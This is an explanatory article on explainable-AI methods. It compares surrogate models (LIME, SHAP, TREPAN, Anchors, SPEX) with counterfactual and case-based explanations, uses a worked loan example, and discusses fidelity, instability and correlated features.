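# Surrogate, counterfactual and case-based explanations of AI decisions compared

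## What question does each kind of explanation answer?

A decision-support system is software that gives a recommendation, score or forecast to a person who makes the decision. Lenders use such systems to judge loan applications, and doctors use them to estimate a patient's risk of disease. Many of these systems contain a black box, a model whose workings users cannot follow because its owner hides them or because they are too complex. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make such models understandable. Three types of method from this field can explain a single recommendation. A surrogate is a simple model that an analyst fits to the complex model's outputs and interprets in its place. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the real one, for which the model gives a different result. A case-based explanation shows past or typical cases similar to the present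 one.

A model takes features as input, such as an applicant's income, and uses them to compute a number called the score. Comparing the score with a threshold gives the decision. Developers seldom write the rule for computing the score by hand. They fit it to training data, a collection of past examples with known results, such as earlier borrowers and whether each of them repaid. The fitted rule can be enormous. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, pointed out that the internal state of a modern model may consist of millions of interdependent variables, which a layperson can hardly reason about.

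How much explanation a system needs depends on what it is used for. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) contrasts software that places online advertisements billions of times a day with software that advises a person. In advertising, only the decisions that somebody questions need an explanation. When software advises a person, that person has to understand every recommendation it makes. Credit scoring is often stricter still, because regulators want the lender to be able to justify any decision the model might make, sometimes before the model goes into use.

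### An invented loan model

This loan model is invented and far simpler than most real ones, so that readers can check any explanation against it. Income and debt are in thousands.

score = income − 2 × debt, less 10 if the applicant has under 2 years in the job

The lender approves the loan if the score is 20 or more. The applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 8 and 1 year in the job. The score is 14, so the lender refuses the loan.

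Anyone who sees this formula can follow it, so the model is readable by design. Short decision trees and lists of rules are too. According to Martens and Provost, only linear models with a few well-understood variables were generally accepted in credit scoring, even where nonlinear ones predicted better. However, Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite research in which readable models performed about as well as opaque ones, especially on well-structured data with meaningful features. Developers often choose an opaque model anyway, because it performs better on their data, takes less preparation or is available off the shelf.

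Suppose the lender keeps the formula hidden. The loan officer and the applicant see only the three features and the refusal, so they depend on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a finished model.

A second distinction is between local explanations, which cover one decision, and global explanations, which cover the model's behaviour as a whole. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats the two distinctions as independent, so a post-hoc method can be local or global. In the loan model, one more year in the job would change the decision for this applicant but make no difference to someone who has held the same job for ten years. A global explanation would have to mention both situations or average over them.

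### Three questions about one refusal

Each family answers its own question about the applicant's refusal.

| Kind of explanation | Question | Explanation of this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Which features drive the output, and how strongly? | Near this applicant, an extra thousand of debt lowers the score twice as much as an extra thousand of income raises it, and having under two years in the job lowers it further. |
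| Counterfactual | What would have changed the result? | With two years in the job instead of one, the applicant would have got the loan. |
| Case-based | What happened to others like this one? | The lender also refused an earlier applicant with an income of 42, a debt of 9 and one year in the job. |

All three sentences are true of the model, but they give different information. The surrogate in the table concerns the score. If the lender lowered its threshold from 20 to 14, the applicant would get the loan and none of the surrogate's weights would change. The counterfactual concerns the decision, so it depends on the threshold, but it gives only one way to cross it. Wachter and colleagues stress that several counterfactuals usually exist for the same decision, and that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to hear about. Their example is a person with an income of £30,000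 who would have received a loan at £45,000. The person can't tell from that statement how the lender weighs income against anything else.

The earlier applicant's case does not single out any feature, so the reader has to work out what the two applicants share and whether the resemblance matters. "What happened" is also ambiguous, because a stored case may record what the lender decided or how the loan turned out. If the lender refused the applicant, there is no loan outcome to record.

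These questions come from a bank of more than 50 that Liao and collaborators compiled by interviewing 20 designers about 16 applications of machine learning. Liao and Varshney describe the bank's nine categories, which include "Why this prediction?" and "How to be that?", meaning how to get a different prediction. They match feature weights to the first, counterfactuals to the second, and examples to both. Similar cases with the same result help to justify a prediction, while a case that differs very little but had the other result shows what a different prediction would take. The most similar stored case with the other result is called the nearest unlike neighbour, and it shows that there is no sharp border between counterfactuals and cases. The bank also includes questions that none of the three families answers, such as how accurate the system is and where its training data came from.

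None of the three kinds of explanation, taken alone, establishes that the model is right. Martens and Provost distinguish explaining how the model works from helping a person understand how the world works; the two coincide only when the model reflects reality. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about beliefs, using the example of somebody who thinks a person is trustworthy because they are a Capricorn. It may be true that the belief would have been different had the person been born in another month, but that is no evidence for astrology. Likewise, the loan model would have approved the applicant if they had been in the job for two years, whether or not people with two years in the job repay more often.

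### Why LIME and SHAP count as surrogates

LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known explanation methods, give users a feature attribution, which is a list of weights showing how much each feature contributed to one output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a patient for whom a model predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. These methods therefore do not obviously belong to the surrogate family. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) accordingly makes attribution the main category, places surrogate methods inside it, and leaves counterfactual and example-based explanations outside.

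The argument for the other label is based on where the weights come from. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one input and uses its coefficients as the weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, proposed viewing any explanation of a prediction as an "explanation model" that approximates the original model. In both LIME and SHAP, this second model adds one amount for each feature present to a starting value. Lundberg and Lee also showed that a weighted linear regression can compute SHAP's amounts. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) extended the argument to eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. All eight approximate the black box locally and differ only in what they count as nearby and how they measure error.

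SHAP fits the label "local surrogate" less well than LIME does. Its values are defined in game theory without regression, and for a linear model with independent features they follow directly from the coefficients. Calling both methods local surrogates is still useful because a surrogate produces outputs that can be compared with the black box's, whereas a list of weights alone offers little to check. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely these outputs match. Whether an explanation describes what actually produced the model's output is a separate and harder question, called faithfulness.

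### Where the three families came from

Case-based reasoning began as a way to solve problems and only later became a way to explain another system's solutions. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace its roots in AI to Roger Schank's 1982 work on memory, which made recalling earlier situations central to problem solving. In 1983 Janet Kolodner, in Schank's group at Yale, followed with CYRUS, a program that answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. In one of Aamodt and Plaza's examples, a financial consultant remembers a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing a loan, basing the decision on the old case. In the "twin systems" reviewed in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), an opaque neural network makes the decision and a more transparent case-based system explains it. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023)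 uses the term case-based explanation for this use of cases to explain a network's decisions.

Surrogates descend from attempts to extract readable rules from neural networks, a line of work that grew in the 1990s from a few earlier papers. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN in the mid-1990s. The program treated the network as a black box, sent it queries and built a decision tree from the outputs. On a set of heart-disease records, the tree's fidelity, the share of test cases on which it agreed with the network, was 94.1%. Its accuracy, the share of patients it classified correctly, was 81.8%, compared with 84.5% for the network.

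Counterfactual explanations came from work on web-page classification and on data-protection law. Martens and Provost wanted to explain why a classifier had marked a web page as unsuitable for advertising, and defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the class. For one page that a model had labelled adult content, the set had six words, including "welcome", which often appears on adult sites in a notice asking visitors to confirm their age. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as containing no legally binding right to an explanation, and companies had reasons not to disclose their algorithms, such as protecting trade secrets. A counterfactual can inform the person concerned without revealing how the algorithm works internally. Wachter and colleagues called it a novel type of explanation, although Martens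 and Provost's sets of words already had the same form.

### Who asks

Different people want different things from explanations. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) sorts them into developers, validators such as auditors, operators who use the output to make decisions, and subjects, whom the decisions are about.

In the loan example, the operator is the loan officer, who must judge whether a particular refusal is sound. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance. Liao and Varshney observe that knowing how a model reached its prediction is not enough for appropriate reliance, since the officer must also be able to tell when the reasoning is flawed. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes decision-makers as buffers between an AI recommendation and more vulnerable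 people, but adds that those who process loan applications may have a relatively weak legal duty to act in the applicant's interest.

Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the applicant, which are to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. The third is close to what researchers call recourse, a change a person can make that reverses an unfavourable decision. A counterfactual does not always provide recourse. The applicant can reach two years in the job by waiting, but cannot become younger, so a counterfactual that required a younger applicant would be useless as advice, although it might give the applicant excellent grounds for a complaint.

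Developers use explanations to look for faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME's weights showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A single odd explanation can prompt a developer to look for this kind of error.

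An auditor usually has to examine more than one decision. An accurate explanation of one refusal doesn't show whether the rule about time in the job puts younger applicants at a disadvantage, because that depends on how the rule affects everyone who applies. Auditors and regulators may also need a degree of formality that can conflict with the simplicity end users want, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes.

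As Martens and Provost remark, these are roles, and one person may fill several. Needs also change within a role. In Liao and Varshney's example, a doctor first learning to use a risk-assessment system wants an overview of the model, and later wants the reasons for one patient's result.

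## How is a surrogate explanation built?

To build a surrogate, an analyst collects inputs, records the black box's output for each one, and fits a simple model to these pairs. The analyst only needs to submit inputs and read the outputs, so the same procedure works for any kind of model. The analyst fits the surrogate to these outputs instead of real results, so if a lender's model refuses a borrower who would have repaid, an accurate surrogate refuses that borrower too.

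### Summarising a whole model with a tree

Suppose a developer wants a global surrogate of the loan model. The developer labels several thousand made-up applicants with the model's decisions and fits a very small decision tree to them. The tree approves anyone with at least 2 years in the job and an income of at least 40, and refuses everyone else. To measure the tree's fidelity, the developer runs new applicants through both the tree and the model.

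| Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Loan model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 30 | approve | approve |
| 45 | 15 | 3 | 15 | refuse | approve |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 30 | approve | refuse |
| 30 | 10 | 4 | 10 | refuse | refuse |
| 38 | 12 | 1 | 4 | refuse | refuse |

The two agree on three of the five applicants, a fidelity of 60%. A real test would use many more applicants. They would also have to be new, because a tree with enough branches can reproduce every label it was fitted to and still imitate the model poorly on other cases.

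TREPAN, the program with which Craven and Shavlik extracted trees from neural networks, shows what an analyst gains from being able to query the black box. Each split in a tree divides the examples, so the lower branches of an ordinary tree rest on very few of them. TREPAN instead generates more inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to a branch, and the network labels them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing any split. To decide which branch to extend next, it computes

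reach × (1 − fidelity)

for each branch. Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those on which tree and network already agree. The program therefore works first on the branches that cause the most disagreement overall. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 splits to keep them readable.

On four data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of the test cases. They were also smaller and more accurate than trees that C4.5, a standard program, fitted directly to the data. For recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, TREPAN's trees had an average of 10 splits, compared with 155 for C4.5's. On another DNA task, TREPAN's trees classified 87.6% of the cases correctly but agreed with the network on only 85.7%, so a surrogate's fidelity must be measured separately from its accuracy.

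A tree of ten splits gives a developer a one-page summary of the whole system. It is less dependable for explaining a single refusal, because the tree's output may differ from the black box's in that case. A local surrogate is meant to be accurate only around a single input, so it does not provide an overview of the system.

### LIME, step by step

LIME first describes the input in terms a person can follow, using a list of ones and zeros that Ribeiro and colleagues call an interpretable representation. For a text, each entry records whether a word is present, even if the black box represents words as long lists of numbers. For an image, each entry records whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. For a table of numbers, LIME divides each numerical feature into ranges, and a 1 means that the value falls in the same range as the original.

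In the loan case, the applicant's ranges might be an income of 35 to 50, a debt of 5 to 12 and under 2 years in the job. The applicant is then represented as (1, 1, 1). LIME makes perturbed samples by switching some entries to 0. The sample (1, 0, 1) keeps the income and the time in the job within their ranges but moves the debt out of its range. The black box only accepts actual figures, so the software has to convert the sample back, perhaps to an income of 44, a debt of 15 and 1 year in the job. The loan model gives these figures a score of 4.

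After collecting a few thousand such scores, LIME looks for the simple model that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L is a distance-weighted squared error, summed over all the samples:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the original input, here the applicant |
| z and z′ | one perturbed sample, written as actual figures (z) and as ones and zeros (z′) |
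| f(z) | the black box's output for the sample |
| g(z′) | the surrogate's output for the same sample |
| πₓ(z) | the weight of the sample, which is larger the closer z is to x |
| Ω(g) | a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a linear model |

The weight of a sample z is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, a sample at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a sample at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. Raising σ to 2 increases the weight at distance 2 to 0.37. The analyst's choice of σ determines which samples count as nearby, so changing it can change the explanation.

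In the standard version g is linear, so it multiplies each entry of z′ by a weight and adds the results. The penalty Ω is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks K features with lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The user sees these weights. In the loan case, the weight for debt would show how much a debt between 5 and 12 raises or lowers the score compared with a debt outside that range.

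In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples, took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about 10 minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues also pointed out that a given representation can't capture some model behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no single patch of the image is responsible, so a list of patches can't explain the label. They suggested estimating how well the surrogate g fits the samples and showing users this estimate along with the weights.

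### A first surrogate for the loan refusal

The loan model is simple enough to explain without the ranges, the distance weights or the penalty. It is enough to fit a linear model by plain least squares to five sampled people with under 2 years in the job.

| Income | Debt | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| 46 | 8 | 1 | 20 |
| 40 | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 52 | 14 | 1.5 | 14 |

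Raising the income by 6 raises the score by 6, raising the debt by 3 lowers it by 6, and changing the time in the job does nothing. The fit is

surrogate score = income − 2 × debt + 0 × years − 10

Percentage agreement is a poor measure of fidelity when the output is a number, so researchers often use R² instead. They add up the squared differences between the surrogate's outputs and the black box's, divide by the sum of the squared differences between the black box's outputs and their average, and subtract the result from 1. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, one that always gives the average output has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R². This surrogate has an R² of 1 on any new set of applicants with under 2 years in the job, because it uses the same formula as the loan model for those applicants.

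The deduction of 10 for a short time in the job is included in the constant, which a list of feature weights usually leaves out. An applicant who saw only the weights would conclude that time in the job has no effect, which is true only among these samples.

### Which steps are free choices

LIME is one of many ways to build a surrogate explanation, although people often treat it as the only one. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), short for "build LIME yourself", splits the process into three modules: interpretable representation, data sampling and explanation generation. The analyst can change each module, although some choices restrict the options for the others.

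Texts and images need an interpretable representation, but a surrogate for a table can use either the raw features or ranges of their values. With ranges, a weight is the effect of a value being inside a range rather than outside it. With raw features, as in the loan surrogate above, a weight is the effect of one more unit. The analyst then has to put all features on a common scale before comparing weights, since a year in the job and a thousand in income are different units.

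If the sampling starts from ranges, the software must pick random figures within them for every sample, which is one reason two runs of LIME on the same input can differ. Sampling the raw figures avoids this step, but the samples must then be close to the input and still include cases with different results. The loan surrogate worked because the analyst fitted it to scores. If the analyst had fitted it to decisions and sampled only people the lender refuses, every sample would have had the same result, leaving no differences to fit.

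The surrogate does not have to be linear either. Sokol and colleagues explained one prediction on an artificial data set shaped like two interlocking crescents. The linear surrogate put part of one crescent in the wrong class, while a small decision tree followed the boundary closely and gave readable conditions. They had picked the point carefully, so the example shows only that the choice of surrogate can matter.

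Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019), in *FAT Forensics*, say that global and local surrogates differ mainly in the region the analyst samples from or gives weight to.

### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

LIME's designers chose its distance weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee instead derived the weights from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the members of a team. If members join one at a time, each member's share is the average change in the total when they join, taken over all possible orders. In SHAP, the features are the members and the black box's output is the total.

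A feature that has not yet been added still needs a value, so SHAP averages over other people's values. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a single reference applicant, who has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and 5 years in the job, and gets the loan with a score of 30. The refused applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 8 and 1 year in the job. Replacing the reference values with these one by one changes the score by −10 for income, +4 for debt and −10 for time in the job, whatever the order. The total change is −16, which gives the refused applicant's score of 14. Debt has a positive SHAP value although its weight in the formula is −2, because the refused applicant owes less than the reference applicant. A SHAP value therefore can't be read in the same way as a regression weight.

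The order of the changes does matter for the decision, coded as 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Changing only the income or only the time in the job lowers the score to 20, which is still enough for a loan. Changing both leads to a refusal, so whichever is changed second accounts for the whole drop from 1 to 0.

| Order of joining | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, years | 0 | 0 | −1 |
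| income, years, debt | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| debt, income, years | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| debt, years, income | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| years, income, debt | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| years, debt, income | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **−½** | **0** | **−½** |

Income and time in the job share the refusal equally. In general, with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

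The sum runs over every set S of other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S have been added. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive weights with three properties. First, the weights and the starting value sum to the black box's output for this input. Second, a missing feature has a weight of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its weight does not fall. LIME's weights can violate the first and third properties.

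The drawback is the number of sets, which doubles with every feature and passes a million at 20. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of sets, using LIME's regression without a complexity penalty and with a different weight for each sample:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

Here s is the number of features present in the sample and C(M, s) is the number of different sets of that size. When s is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the black box exactly for the reference input and for the applicant. In the loan example, each of the other six sets has a weight of ⅓, and the regression returns −½, 0 and −½, the same values as in the table.

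With more features, the weights become very uneven. Out of ten features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights favour only samples close to the complete input. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer calls to the black box than an earlier method that sampled orders separately for each feature.

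### Rules instead of weights

Some surrogates give conditions under which the result stays the same. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed rules that are sufficient near one input, meaning that while a rule's conditions hold, the black box nearly always gives the same result, whatever the other features are. A rule's precision is the share of the inputs it applies to that get this result, and its coverage is the share of all inputs it applies to.

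*Anchors* builds a rule one condition at a time, as *MAnchors* (2025) describes. The program tries each possible condition and estimates the precision of the resulting rule by querying the black box on perturbed inputs. If any rules reach the required precision, it returns the one with the widest coverage. Otherwise, it keeps the most precise rule and adds another condition.

For the refused applicant, the search might begin with "under 2 years in the job", but people with high incomes still get loans despite that. Adding "income of 40 or less" leaves only a few exceptions, such as a person with an income of 40 and a debt of 5, whose score is exactly 20. Adding "debt above 5" removes the remaining exceptions. The finished rule guarantees a refusal, but it doesn't show that an extra thousand of debt lowers the score twice as much as a missing thousand of income.

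An analyst can also fit a tree once and read the rules from its branches. *ReasonX* (2026) compared this approach with *Anchors* on 100 test cases. On average, the tree's rules were more precise and had wider coverage. They also took between a tenth and a hundredth of the time to produce, because *Anchors* has to query the black box again for every case. *Anchors* produced shorter rules and always returned one, while *ReasonX* sometimes returned none, so its averages may partly reflect which cases it could handle.

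### Surrogates for language models

A language model's input can contain hundreds of words, and their combined effect often differs from the sum of their separate effects. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word its own weight count both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the praise comes from the two words together. Some surrogates give a weight to every possible combination of features, but in practice they can handle only about 20 features.

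SPEX builds a surrogate from a small number of word combinations. It hides different sets of words, records the model's output each time, and fits a sum of terms to those outputs. Each term corresponds to one set of words, and is added when an even number of those words is hidden and subtracted when the number is odd. The term for "never" and "fails", for example, changes sign when one word is hidden and changes back when both are, as in a double negative. A text of several hundred words has far too many possible terms to test individually, but SPEX assumes that only a few matter. It chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover a message from a noisy signal, so that it can decode the large terms from the outputs.

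Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on 10,000 new random patterns of hidden words or sentences for each input. They call the resulting R² "faithfulness", but it compares only outputs, so it measures fidelity.

| Input | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
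| Questions about several articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| Questions about several articles, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Questions about one passage, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |

SPEX has the best score in every row, though its lead ranges from small to large. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, it used about 100 terms on average. SHAP's negative scores are less serious than they look, because SHAP values are defined to add up to the output for the complete text, which doesn't make them good at predicting the output when many words are missing.

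In tests, SPEX needed between about 16,000 and 43,000 calls to the model for each explanation. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold at equal fidelity in *ProxySPEX*. They had noticed that when a combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Gradient-boosted trees, which are long sums of small decision trees, are good at finding this pattern. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the language model's outputs and then extracts about 200 terms from them, so the readable surrogate is a summary of a larger, unreadable one. ProxySPEX's fidelity was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a lasso surrogate with one weight per feature. The trees do less well when a combination matters but its parts do not.

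Terms extracted from the trees also contain the trees' errors. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which computes Shapley values for combinations of features exactly from the trees and can then add an estimated correction for those errors. Across 54 data sets, including text, images and tables, it came closer to the true values than ProxySPEX and an extension of Kernel SHAP did, and it works with more than 1,000 features. For pairs and larger combinations, the correction's random error grows quickly with the number of features, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features or for very large numbers of calls to the model.

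These methods need only a model's outputs, so they also work on closed models. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the word "trolley". SPEX identified a combination of both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

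The fidelity tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX used models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so the figures may not hold for the systems people now use. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, graded SPEX on five levels of evidence and found that it partly met three and did not address the other two. One objection is that even researchers find combinations of words hard to interpret. Another is that the human annotations used to check SPEX only listed relevant facts, without showing how they combine. Yu is one of the designers of SPEX.

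## When does a surrogate misdescribe the model or its decision?

The first loan surrogate gave time in the job a weight of zero, because everyone in its sample had under 2 years in the job. Suppose the analyst draws a new sample in which half the people have 1 year in the job and half have 3. The loan model deducts 10 points from the first half and nothing from the second, and a straight line between those two values rises by 5 points a year. The new fit is

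surrogate score = income − 2 × debt + 5 × years − 15

This surrogate matches the loan model on every sampled person, so its R² is 1. The table shows the outputs of both for the refused applicant, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 8, as time in the job increases.

| Years in job | Loan model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14, refuse | 14, refuse |
| 1.9 | 14, refuse | 18.5, refuse |
| 2 | 24, approve | 19, refuse |
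| 2.5 | 24, approve | 21.5, approve |
| 3 | 24, approve | 24, approve |

At 2 years in the job, the model approves the loan and the surrogate predicts a refusal. If many applicants had this income and debt, and their time in the job was spread evenly between 1 and 3 years, the surrogate would predict 90% of the decisions correctly. All its errors would be for people with 2 to 2.2 years in the job, and anyone who followed the surrogate would wait about ten weeks longer than necessary. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023) point out in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 99% of the time can still mislead in the remaining 1% of cases. High fidelity on a sample also doesn't guarantee that the surrogate will match the model on a case outside that sample.

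The weight depends on the neighbourhood. Samples with 1.9 and 2.1 years in the job would give a weight of 50 per year, and that surrogate would also fit its sample perfectly. A decision tree could avoid the problem by splitting at 2 years, but an analyst who can't see inside the model doesn't know in advance that it contains a step. Sokol and colleagues therefore planned separate measures of how well a surrogate follows the nearest decision boundary, imitates the model locally, and imitates it overall.

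### Different weights from run to run

LIME draws its samples at random. If an analyst samples only four people, each equally likely to have 1 or 3 years in the job, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four have the same time in the job, and the fit then can't detect its effect. Otherwise, the fit gives a weight of 5. Larger samples make it very unlikely that everyone has the same time in the job, but a weight of 5 still gives the wrong decision at 2 years.

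For tabular data, LIME adds more randomness by picking arbitrary values within each range. Earlier researchers had reported unstable explanations without finding the cause, which Sokol and colleagues traced to this step. The step is unnecessary if the analyst samples actual values first and then converts them into ranges. Some randomness remains unless the analyst also fixes the seed, the number that starts the random generator. Fixing the seed makes the explanation repeatable but not more accurate.

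SHAP also samples, and for small models researchers can measure the error this causes by computing the exact Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva did this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) for decision trees trained on six public data sets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features. SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs. For about 30%, it put more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order (ten features form 45 pairs).

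In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) used an estimator that takes enough samples to keep the error below a chosen limit of 0.0015 with a probability of 98.5%. This guarantee limits the estimate's distance from the exact Shapley value, but the exact value may itself describe the model poorly.

### Correlated features and impossible applicants

Suppose everyone in the sample, like the refused applicant, had debt equal to a fifth of their income. The surrogate could then use income − 2 × debt, 0.6 × income or 3 × debt, because all three give the same number for each person, even though the first gives debt a negative weight and the last a positive one. When features are correlated (they rise and fall together), the outputs alone may not reveal which of them the model uses.

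LIME and Kernel SHAP avoid this by changing features independently, but the resulting samples can include people who could not exist. A dishonest owner can exploit them to hide a biased model. Such samples also cause problems when everyone is honest, as a study of about 72,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club shows. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict default. Their simulated lender refused anyone whose estimated risk exceeded 23%.

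One test of whether a feature mattered was to replace it with its average. A refused applicant had asked for $28,000, and replacing this amount with the average of about $11,900 reversed the decision. However, all the loans ran for three years at 13% interest, so the amount determined the monthly instalment. The test left the instalment unchanged, about $540 too high for the smaller loan, so the model had approved an application that nobody could have made.

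Fernández-Loría and colleagues also tried replacing each feature with a prediction from the applicant's other features, based on loans the system would approve. The loan amount was now only $123 above its predicted value, and the refusal was instead explained by an income $32,568 below its predicted value. They took this to mean that similar applicants ask for similar amounts. But the instalment was among the predictors, so the regression would have returned nearly the original amount for any loan. Similarly, the two ends of the credit-score range matched their predictions exactly for all four loans in the comparison. This method gives more realistic applications, but it hides the effect of any feature that another feature duplicates.

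One version of SHAP, which averages only over people who share the features already added, has a different flaw. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two papers showing that this version can give large weights to irrelevant features. For example, the loan model does not use age, but if younger applicants tend to have spent less time in the job, learning someone's age changes their expected score, so this version gives age some weight.

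A joint weight for correlated features would avoid both problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate weights can fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group weights can succeed. In the Lending Club data, the amount and the instalment would form one group. *Sum-of-Parts* builds neural networks that learn their groups during training, so it does not directly help a lender explain a model already in use.

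### Why methods disagree

Two methods can give the same feature opposite signs without either being wrong. The refused applicant's debt, for example, had a regression weight of −2 but a SHAP value of +4. SHAP values also change with the choice of reference applicant. If the reference is an approved applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 2 and 5 years in the job, the SHAP value of income changes from −10 to +10 and that of debt from +4 to −12.

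To judge between methods, researchers need questions with known answers. Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responds at all to small changes in the feature. For each of eight data sets, they trained ten neural networks, took 20 inputs and found the true answers by changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Integrated Gradients averages the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the real one, and its results also depended on the reference. LIME and two methods based on slopes near the input sometimes did much better on the five tabular data sets. No method clearly beat guessing on the three image data sets. Both questions concern a small neighbourhood around the input, which favours methods that use only that neighbourhood,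 so the ranking might differ for other questions.

### A large weight with no effect on the decision

An exact description of the score can still misdescribe the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed an example with three features, each either 0 or 1:

score = A1 + A2 + 10 × A1 × A3 + 10 × A2 × A3

Suppose a model scores cases on three features, A1, A2 and A3, and the decision is yes if the score is 1 or more. When all three features equal 1, the score is 22. With 0 as the reference value for each feature, the Shapley values for the score are 6, 6 and 10, so A3 appears to matter most. Yet A3 can't alter the decision, which is yes whenever A1 or A2 is 1. In that case the score reaches the threshold without A3, and if both are 0, the score is 0 whatever A3 is.

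The Shapley values for the decision are instead ½, ½ and 0, which correctly shows that A3 has no effect. But the score A1 × A2, with the same threshold, gives the same three values even though its rule is "A1 and A2". The table shows which feature changes the decision from no to yes in each case.

| Order of joining | "A1 or A2" | "A1 and A2" |
|---|---|---|
| A1 before A2 | A1 | A2 |
| A2 before A1 | A2 | A1 |

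Under an "or" rule, the feature that joins first gets the credit, while under an "and" rule the feature that joins second gets it. Each feature joins first in half of the orders, so averaging gives each one ½ under both rules and hides a difference that matters to anyone who wants another result. Changing one feature reverses the decision under "and", but both have to change under "or".

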